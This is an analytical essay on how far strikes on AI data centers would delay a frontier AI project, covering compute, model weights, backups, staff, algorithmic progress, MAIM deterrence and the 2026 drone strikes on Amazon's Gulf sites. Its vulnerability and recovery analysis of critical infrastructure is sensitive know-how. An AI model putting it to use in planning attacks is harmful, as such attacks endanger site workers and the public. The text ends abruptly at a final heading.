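# How Far Bombing Data Centers Would Delay an AI Project

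## What does an AI project need, and which parts can be bombed?

An AI data center, roughly as the research group Epoch AI defines it, is a building or group of nearby buildings that runs chips specialized for AI. The companies that develop the most capable models depend on these sites, and since 2025 several writers on AI and security have discussed the possibility that one state might bomb them to hold back another. If a strike destroyed a building full of chips, the delay to the project that used them would depend on more than the price of the damage. Much of what the project needs would be somewhere else, and what it lost might be replaced quickly, slowly or never, depending on who is trying to replace it.

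### The parts of a project

A frontier project works on the most capable models of its day. It needs chips, buildings with electric power, trained models, code and data, skilled staff, and factories somewhere that keep making new chips.

The most obvious loss would be the chips. People in the field call the calculation that chips supply "compute", and Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, all with wide margins of error, of the compute available to three companies at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.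 A strike could therefore destroy one company's property and set back another company's research, though the second company might already have contracts for space elsewhere.

These chips do two kinds of work. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a strike could slow a project by leaving its researchers fewer chips for experiments, even if it didn't interrupt a large training run. The project could respond by moving chips from customers to researchers, but it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips.

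The chips also need halls, a cooling plant, transformers and a grid connection, and a heavy strike may wreck most of these too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that builders still take them from empty land to operation in under two years. That is a reasonable first guess at how long a well-funded owner would need to replace one from nothing, if suppliers and power companies cooperate. It might take less time if the grid connection survived.

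Bombing a data center destroys only the copies of the trained model stored there. The model is a set of numbers, called weights, kept in files. A current model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive, so a project can easily keep copies elsewhere. The same is true of the code and the training data, though the data take up more room. If a training run is in progress, the project also loses whatever the run had done since someone last saved a copy to another place.

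Most of the staff would survive too. A strike would kill or injure technicians and guards at the site, but researchers work in offices elsewhere and use the chips over a network. Their survival matters because few people can do their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

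Finally, an AI project needs chip factories. Most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan, often an ocean away from the data centers they supply, so they would keep working after a strike on a data center. Attacking or blockading them would be a separate and much larger undertaking, with larger estimated effects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judge that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world gave up both its existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. That estimate does not apply to bombing a data center, which would destroy the most expensive part of a project but leave the project able to buy replacements if anyone will sell them.

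### Why anyone proposes this

The best-known proposal came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might be able to dominate every other state, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project first. Their methods could range from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centers and their power supply. If every state expects such sabotage, the three argue,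 none will dare to race. They think the world is already close to this condition and that states should make it more stable, for instance by telling one another how they would respond to particular acts and by building data centers far from cities.

In a reply to critics that September, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by preemption. They said MAIM's purpose was to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they can better verify.

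Some proposed treaties would also rely on force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to forbid large training runs. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but Article XII would allow military action to destroy AI hardware.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a dangerous threshold after deciding to pursue it. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a system of mutual threats is stable only if rivals can detect a forbidden project and respond within that time. They add that states could lengthen it by dismantling data centers and chip plants. Bombing is a violent way to do the same thing, and its value to the attacker depends on how much breakout time it adds.

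All of these schemes assume that destroying hardware would delay an AI project, but researchers disagree about whether the delay would be long enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the victim can rebuild its data centers and move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in sites too large and too hot to put underground easily. Delaney's version of the argument, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts Chinese sabotage of American AI only if it delays American development by six months or more.

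### Two clocks

Delaney's six-month figure is for the delay in AI development, not the time needed for repairs.

Rebuild time is how long a project takes to regain the capacity it had on the day of the attack. Delay to a milestone is how much later the project reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack.

A hypothetical project has 100 units of compute and needs 1,200 unit-months of calculation to reach its goal, which would take a year if undisturbed. On the first day, a strike destroys 60 of the units. Replacements arrive at an even pace and bring the project back to 100 units after twelve months, so its rebuild time is one year. During that year, however, it has 70 units on average and does 840 unit-months of work. The remaining 360 take 3.6 months at full capacity, so the project reaches its goal 3.6 months late.

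The delay depends as much on the pattern of deliveries as on the date of the last one. If all 60 replacement units had arrived together at the end of the year, the rebuild would have taken the same time, but the project would have done only 480 unit-months of work in the meantime and the delay would have been 7.2 months.

A project can even reach its goal without rebuilding at all. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the calculation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, a project that lost two-thirds of its chips and never replaced one could train a given model about a year later than it otherwise would have. The rebuild time would be infinite and the delay one year. (This is probably too kind to the bombed project, because finding better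 methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips.)

A project that rebuilds can also lose ground to its rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of compute and expect to grow at that pace. If a strike hits one and it spends the next year getting back to 100, the other will have 400 by then. If both then quadruple every year, the bombed project stays a year behind, with a quarter of its rival's compute. Rebuilding restores its original capacity but not its position relative to its rival, which is what matters if the goal is to get there first.

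### Three starting positions

Barnett and Scher say it is an open research question how long an actor would take to make its own chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability, and that the answer depends on where the actor starts. Three starting positions differ so much that a single estimate of the delay from a strike would be misleading for at least two of them.

A large project has many sites and priority access to new chips. The leading American developers come closest to this description. For such a project, the chips already installed (the stock) matter less than the new ones arriving each month (the flow). Suppose a project has 100 units of chips, is on course to quadruple them within a year, and loses 20 in a strike that doesn't affect deliveries. It gets back to 100 in less than two months and reaches 400 just under two weeks late. This calculation assumes there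 is space to install the new chips. If they were meant for the data hall that was destroyed, the delay is longer.

A large project can also look for chips that others are using. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from a competitor, xAI, so a contract can move this much capacity from one developer to another. The deal was expensive, however, and rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year as supply tightened. The world's AI chips are also spread across many sites. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or about half a percent each on average, although the largest hold far more and the size of the largest site has been doubling every seven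 months.

A supply-limited project has few domestic chips and restricted imports. China is the nearest real example, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

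If a project gains chips at a steady rate, the time it needs to replace lost capacity equals the delay in reaching every higher level of capacity. For example, a project that has 100 units, gains two a month and loses 20 needs ten months to get back to 100, and it reaches every level above 100 ten months late. A government could order other users to hand over their chips, which would help the project but wouldn't increase the country's total supply.

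An isolated project has one or two sites and no legal supply of chips. It might belong to a state that stayed outside a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, whose members would refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking machines. The draft would also bar members from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) together outside monitored facilities, so few unmonitored chips would be left for anyone to buy. One strike could destroy half or all of what such a project has.

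Smuggling would be the remaining way to get chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. But those smugglers supplied one of the world's largest trading economies while chips were on open sale in most of the countries around it. An isolated state under a working treaty would have neither advantage. After a strike, it could still have its weights, code and researchers but not know when it would get more chips.

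## Would the trained model and the know-how survive?

Copying a trained model to another site takes minutes or hours, so almost any project could protect its model in advance, though some have good reasons to keep few copies. Know-how is harder to copy than a file, but bombing would also destroy it less easily because it is spread across staff, published papers and the models themselves.

### The size of the files

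A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can be downloaded by anyone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files, lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte) each. At half a byte per weight, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). They are larger because the four-bit format adds a small scaling factor for every 32 weights, and because Moonshot left several parts of the model at higher precision, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists. Other large models are smaller. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on personal AI computers, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, at 900 gigabytes in a similar format.

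To resume an interrupted training run, a project needs a larger file, called a checkpoint. It usually stores each weight in four bytes, along with running averages of recent corrections kept by the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step. The common Adam optimizer keeps two averages per weight, each also taking four bytes, so the checkpoint needs twelve bytes per weight, or 34 terabytes for a model of K3's size. Moonshot used a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer that normally keeps only one average per weight, which reduces the total to eight bytes per weight, or 22 terabytes. These estimates assume the usual design, and a real checkpoint could be somewhat larger or smaller.

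The table shows how long it takes to copy each file over a link with no other traffic. A gigabit per second is the speed of a good office connection, and large data centers commonly have links of 100 gigabits per second or more.

| File, for a model of K3's size | Size | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
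| Finished weights at two bytes each | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Checkpoint, Muon optimizer | 22 TB | 2 days | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Checkpoint, Adam optimizer | 34 TB | 3 days | 7.5 hours | 45 minutes |

A project with a fast link could therefore send a checkpoint to another city every night and never lose much more than a day of training. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. One day is less than 2% of such a run. If Mistral had kept all its checkpoints in the same building as the chips, a strike in the last week would have destroyed nearly two months of training.

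### Where the copies are

A company that sells access to a model has to load the weights at every site that serves customers. The model Kimi K3 barely fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Each such server has to hold the whole model. A company that serves customers from ten cities therefore has copies in ten cities, even if nobody made a backup. If it rents from several cloud companies, each of them has copies on its machines. Destroying every copy would mean attacking most of the company's sites, often in more than one country.

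With an open-weight model like K3, even that wouldn't be enough, since an unknown number of people have downloaded it. Any project that lost all its own models could start again from the best public one, which in July 2026 was not far behind the best private ones. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated K3 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a general index of ability. If a treaty stopped companies from publishing new weights, the best public model would fall further behind the best private ones over time.

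Unreleased models are more vulnerable to an attack than released ones. They have no customers, so there may be no reason to load them at more than one or two sites. The same is true of models still in training and those in secret state projects that never serve the public. These are also the models that a rival would most want to stop.

A model's owner has a reason to keep few copies of the weights, because each backup is another copy that a thief could steal. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The usual defenses are to keep the weights on few machines, give few people access to them and limit how much data can leave. Anthropic, for example, announced in May 2025 that it was limiting the rate of outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. Such limits work because weights are large compared with the text that a model sends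 to its users. If a site could send out only 50 gigabytes a day, sending K3's weights would take a month and sending a 22-terabyte checkpoint would take more than fourteen months. The limit would also slow the owner's off-site backups, unless the owner made an exception for them.

Owners can make exceptions, such as setting up a separate encrypted link to one backup site or driving a checkpoint there on a disk. Each exception gives thieves another way to steal the model, so a project that worries more about theft than about bombs will allow few of them.

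Encryption makes a stolen copy useless, but the owner must then protect the key. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to secure AI. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights, code and data even while a program is using them, is fourth on the resulting list. A tamper-proof module to guard the weights is eighth. Either could leave a project with intact backups that it can't open if the only keys were in hardware that the strike destroyed. A second set of keys stored elsewhere would solve this, but the project would have to guard that set too.

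### What else a project would want back

Weights alone are enough to run a model but not to make the next one. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of software for its training systems along with K3's weights. To make its next model, a bombed project would need its own versions of all of this, plus its data and notes.

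Engineers keep the code on many machines. Training text is also easy to copy. A collection of 30 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read) takes up roughly 120 terabytes and would cross a 100-gigabit link in under three hours. Ten petabytes of video would take more than nine days on the same link, so a project might well keep just one copy and accept the risk of losing it. The project could gather public material again, but not always what it had paid people to write or record. Some customers did lose data in strikes on data centers in the Gulf.

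Training environments are another large expense. These are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, that a model practices on and a checker grades. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of this material comes from outside suppliers, who may have copies.

Experiment records may be the easiest thing to overlook. They take up little space, but they may hold the results of more computation than the finished models do, because experiments can use more compute than final training runs. If the records were destroyed, researchers would remember the main findings but would be less likely to remember the exact settings, or which of several hundred ideas had failed and why. They would have to use scarce chips to find out again.

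### What a model is worth without chips

A saved model can't run without chips, but the project won't have to repeat the training run once it gets new ones. For a model like Mistral's, that run takes two months on 4,000 chips. If a few chips survive, the project can use the model immediately.

Suppose a project has 10,000 chips left. One running copy of K3 needs eight B300s or, according to Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide, 16 of the slightly older GB200s or 32 of the still older H200s. The project could therefore run 1,250 copies on 10,000 B300s, 625 on GB200s, or 312 on H200s.

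Each of those copies can work for many users at once, so the number of copies understates what the project could do. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a better measure, a test that replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing real software and adds agents until responses become slower than a set target. Nvidia reports 57.5 simultaneous agents for each GB300 chip and 1.4 for each H200, running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a target of 30 tokens a second. At those rates, 10,000 surviving GB300s could run 575,000 coding agents, compared with 14,000 on the same number of H200s. The true gap is probably narrower, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 one. The counts are also rough because Artificial Analysis gives the slowest target as 20 tokens a second rather than 30.

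If the project had 100,000 GB300s before the strike and only these 10,000 survived, it could use 4,000 of them for a training run of about Mistral's size and still run 345,000 agents on the other 6,000. The agents could write code, check proofs and plan experiments, but they would have few chips for testing their ideas, because every experiment on a new model would need some of the same chips. The project would keep the abilities it had at the time of the attack but improve on them more slowly.

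Better software would let the project do more with its surviving chips. The vLLM developers ran K3 on 16 chips at 118 tokens a second for a single user. They raised the speed to 370 on the same chips by adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks together. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Newer chips probably account for part of that fall, so a project that couldn't buy them would benefit less.

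### Skill that documents leave out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and concluded that much of the work rested on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and that documents don't fully convey. The designers' computer programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so someone had to judge when to trust the results. New designers learned this judgment by working for years beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for a generation, the skill could die out, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it from the written record.

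They also pointed to other countries' bomb programs. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still took until 1949 to test one. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and still took about five years to build a bomb after deciding to. Much of the time in both countries went into producing plutonium, which weakens the evidence, but neither country built its bomb just by following instructions.

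AI development also relies on tacit knowledge. An engineer who has seen several large training runs go wrong can often tell from a few graphs whether the fault is in the data, the optimizer or a broken chip. But the argument from tacit knowledge mostly favors a project that loses its buildings and keeps its people, because the people have the skill. On MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, they would lose it only after many years without practice.

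Practice doesn't require many chips, either. *A.X K2 Technical Report (2026)* describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights that its developers planned to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s. A large project could lose nearly all its chips and still have that many. An isolated project that lost its only site might not, and its engineers would then have to learn from other people's papers until new chips came.

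AI skill is also easier to write down than weapons design, because so much of it ends up as code. When Moonshot published its program for one of K3's central calculations, an outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, rewrote it to run better on H100 chips. The vLLM developers then checked the improvements on much newer chips within a day. They had to work through many practical details to make K3 run well, but their long account of these details is public, as is the resulting code.

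### How quickly rivals catch up

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model to reason at length before it answers, but didn't publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose engineers had seen what o1 could do, released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 (2026)* cites technical commentary that attributes R1's low cost to its design, heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and clever engineering under American export controls.

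Moonshot's K3 is a more recent case. Artificial Analysis ranked it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work with thousands of files. Moonshot estimates that K3's design gets about two and a half times as much from the same compute as the design of Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

A bombed project could learn from its rivals in the same way, so even a total loss of its records would probably set its methods back by months rather than years. It might learn less if the leading companies became more secretive or a treaty restricted research.

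Some of this catching up, however, relies on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with 3% of the compute that had gone into training that model. A bombed project could distill from its own model if the weights survived. Otherwise it would need access to somebody else's model, and a public one would be the obvious choice.

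### How fast methods improve

The most valuable know-how for a project short of chips is how to do the same work with fewer of them. Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress. They calculate effective compute by multiplying physical compute by the accumulated gains.

Several estimates are close to the trend Scher and colleagues cite, in which the compute needed falls to a third each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three: an Epoch AI figure that the required compute halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an academic estimate of about threefold. More recent work has widened the range. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure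 is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall figure of these. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to match a level of ability, and its average depends partly on weights the author chose by judgment.

If a strike left the project with a tenth of its chips and nothing else changed, it could train a model as good as today's after about two years if the computing power needed fell threefold a year, after one year if it fell tenfold, and in under seven months if it fell sixtyfold. The sixtyfold rate applies only to levels that someone has already reached, when the project can learn from stronger models and copy published methods. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon the project could return to its earlier level, but a poor guide to how soon it could pass that level.

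All three calculations also assume that methods improve as quickly for a project with few chips as for one with many. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* now offers evidence against this. In its experiments, some innovations improved efficiency more in larger training runs. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's models are based. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of a quadrillion operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Most of the other innovations in the study gave small gains at any scale, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold.

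Developers seemed to find a steady stream of better methods between the 2010s and the 2020s, but much of the gain may have come from using a few good ones in ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. A bombed project would be in roughly that position, without growing compute. If it could count only on the small gains that work at any scale, and these added up to a tenfold improvement in a decade, it would need ten years to make up for losing nine-tenths of its chips.

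Ten years is almost certainly too pessimistic. The experiments tested training methods but not better data or the later stages of training, both of which have contributed a lot recently. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. The study also extended its results to a scale about 100,000 times larger than its largest runs, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far. The study is still a reason to prefer the lower half of Epoch AI's range for a project that has just lost most of its compute, though a rival with growing compute may do considerably better.

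### Can know-how be bombed?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that algorithmic work is hard to disrupt by striking particular places because it is less and less tied to them. This is right about buildings but applies less to the people who do the work. They could leave, or an attacker could kill them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025.

A company's more likely problem is that its researchers leave. Researchers who expect to wait a year for chips will get offers from laboratories that have them, and the best researchers will get the most offers. If they move to another company in the same country, the country keeps their skills and only the company suffers. A government that had put its surviving chips under one leading project might even want them to move there. If they go abroad, the country loses their skills too, and the loss grows with each month that the chips are missing.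 A state can make leaving difficult, and Iraq kept its nuclear scientists after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

A few deaths or resignations would also do the most damage to a small, isolated project, which can't easily hire replacements. One person may be the only expert on the network that links the chips, and the others can't start a large run without that person. In a large laboratory, several people usually understand each part of the system.

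Saved models now make up for part of this. They write much of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of the skill that used to leave with an engineer is also in the weights. K3 scored 48.3 on a set of 30 tasks that test whether an AI agent can invent useful machine-learning methods within five hours, close to Claude Fable 5's 49.9. Running a laboratory takes far more than completing five-hour tasks, and a model has no record of why a team made a particular choice two years ago unless someone saved the notes. But a team that has lost its expert in programming the chips directly, for example, can now use a model for some of that work, as long as it still has a server to run the model on.

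## What happened to data centers that were actually destroyed?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones set fire to a data center in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. More than six months later, AWS was still replacing equipment in the country and had set no date for a full return to service. By then most of its customers there had resumed work on AWS computers elsewhere. They recovered sooner because they needed only backups and other computers to run their programs, while AWS had to repair buildings in a war zone.

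### The attack on Amazon's Gulf sites

AWS rents computers to businesses, universities and governments. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes how AWS spreads these computers out to limit the effect of any one accident. It has 39 regions, including three in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, so data can pass between them with very little delay. If one data center fails, others in its zone usually take over its work. If a whole zone fails, customers who have set up their programs in several zones can keep running them in the others.

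The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, something hit an AWS data center in the Emirati zone mec1-az2. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's first notice, which mentioned only "objects", sparks and fire. Firefighters cut the building's power, including its backup generators. A second Emirati zone, mec1-az3, also went down, and a zone in Bahrain went down on 2 March. According to The Stack, AWS took nearly 36 hours to say that drones were responsible.

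Drones hit two buildings in the UAE directly. In Bahrain, one came down close to a building and put the zone out of service. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. Its sites have redundant power, water and network connections, but backup generators could not supply power once the fire department had ordered them off.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that recovery plans that relied on having several zones failed when two Emirati zones were lost at the same time. In a hypothetical region with three zones, each zone can do 100 units of work and is doing 60. If one fails, the other two can take on its work by running at 90 each. If two fail, the last zone can do only 100 of the 180 units, so almost half the work stops even if every customer has planned for a failure.

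### Six months of repairs

AWS raised its estimate of the recovery time as the damage became clearer. On 2 March it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections in the UAE. By the next morning it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and in April a second zone there failed, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Morales) describes an internal memo from about this time, in which AWS classed some zones in both countries as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and others as impaired but working, and gave no timeline for a return to normal.

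On 30 April AWS said restoration would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Some programs in the UAE were still running normally, but the company had stopped charging customers in both regions and urged them to leave. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site later in the year, and Iranian state media claimed that the site had been destroyed.

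The most complete account of the damage came on 15 September, 198 days after the first strike. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS gave up on recovering anything held only in the Emirati zone mec1-az2 or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what the region was designed to withstand. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and on equipment shared across the UAE region. It said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would say more in the coming months. It promised its next report on Bahrain in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike.

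Six months is not very long to repair a badly damaged data center, since builders take up to two years to construct a large one on empty land. That also isn't necessarily the fastest possible repair time, because Iran hit the Bahrain site again while AWS was trying to restore it, and any owner would hesitate to install new machines before the attacks stopped.

AWS could also afford to wait. daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* gives an estimate of $150 million for the charges AWS had waived after two months. That is less than 0.4% of AWS's $42.2 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for the year, including about $18 billion in Louisiana, far from the conflict. A company in this position may sensibly put its new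 servers elsewhere and repair the damaged site later. An AI project that had lost its only site would be in more of a hurry to rebuild, though it would still have to worry about a second attack.

### How quickly the customers moved

Several well-known customers were back online within days. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved to other cloud regions overnight, according to daily.dev. In the first week of the outage, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that Careem, the food delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa, and the financial companies Alaan and Hubpay were working again after outages or slowdowns.

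EnterpriseAM itself had the same problem. It moved its website to another AWS region, and its staff restored the missing articles and other data by hand from copies in their office systems. A program can run on almost any rented server but is of little use without its data, and AWS's main storage service in the UAE was then accepting new files more reliably than it returned old ones. Customers therefore had to wait unless they had a recent copy elsewhere, and those whose only copies were in mec1-az2 or Bahrain eventually learned that their data could not be recovered.

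Banks had more trouble recovering. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and call center were still down when EnterpriseAM published its list of recovered companies. A bank has to make sure no payment disappears or goes through twice, so it can't just restart from the previous night's backup. Emirati rules also require banks to keep customer data in the country, which makes it harder to move to servers abroad.

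In its September notice, AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It didn't say how long a typical customer took. The companies that recovered in a night or a few days are probably among the faster ones, since a company running a consumer app has more reason to announce that it is back online than a small firm has to announce that it lost its records. A fair guess is that customers with good backups took days or a few weeks.

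The moves were possible because the rest of AWS had spare capacity. If all 39 regions were the same size and 60% full, the 37 regions outside the UAE and Bahrain could have taken on all the work of those two and ended up about 63% full. If the regions had been 97% full, the remaining 37 could not have taken all the displaced customers, even if those customers had good backups.

### Other sites in the same war

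As well as AWS, the war affected a site owned by the British developer Pure Data Centre Group, and a strike hit an Iranian bank's data center. Morales reports that Iran threatened Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies after an alleged attack on a bank in Tehran killed several employees.

Iran also said on 2 April that it had damaged a data center in the UAE belonging to the American software company Oracle. Morales treats this strike as fact, but *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the UAE denied it. Five days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening a large AI data center that OpenAI and its partners were building in the UAE. This was the closest the war came to the kind of site a frontier AI project depends on.

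Some developers paused their investments in the region. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. One cheap drone probably couldn't destroy a campus of that size, but three of them had just closed three AWS zones, and insurers have to account for closures as well as physical damage when they set prices. Lenders usually want insurance on what they finance, so an owner who could fund repairs in peacetime might not be able to raise the money during a war.

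It is harder to say how much investment the strikes stopped. OpenAI had planned since May 2025 to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex in the UAE, and by September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease. But about nine months of that delay came before the first drone attack, so the war can't be the whole reason. The Emirati government hasn't given up on the industry and is considering underground data centers.

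### Fires in South Korea and France

On 26 September 2025 a backup battery caught fire in a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were preparing to move it. The fire burned for about 22 hours. It destroyed the equipment behind 96 government computer systems, and the operators had to shut down the undamaged systems as well, so 709 stopped working in all.

Only about a quarter of the systems were working after two weeks, even though nobody was attacking the site and the government badly wanted its services back. More than 90% were working by early November. Officials had hoped to re-create the 96 burned systems at another center, in the city of Daegu, within about four weeks, but the last of them took until around the end of December. South Korea had other government data centers with space, but most of the systems had no working duplicate there, so staff had to find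 or order servers, install the software and recover the data for each one.

The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of G-Drive, a shared storage system where civil servants kept their working files, and there was no other copy. Officials said it was too large to back up elsewhere, but a 100-gigabit-per-second link could have copied it to another city in about 19 hours. The obstacle was the cost of a second storage system, which someone had decided not to pay for.

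On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one of four data centers at the French cloud company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg and damaged part of another. All four lost power. The internet research firm Netcraft counted 3.6 million websites that went offline. OVHcloud began to restart the undamaged buildings within about two weeks. The company makes its own servers, and its founder, Octave Klaba, said it would build thousands of replacements within weeks.

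Some customers lost their data for good. The developers of the online game Rust couldn't recover what players had built on the European servers that burned. Other customers had paid OVHcloud for backups, but it had stored them in the same building as the originals. In 2023 a French court ordered the company to pay compensation for this.

### Ukraine moves its data first

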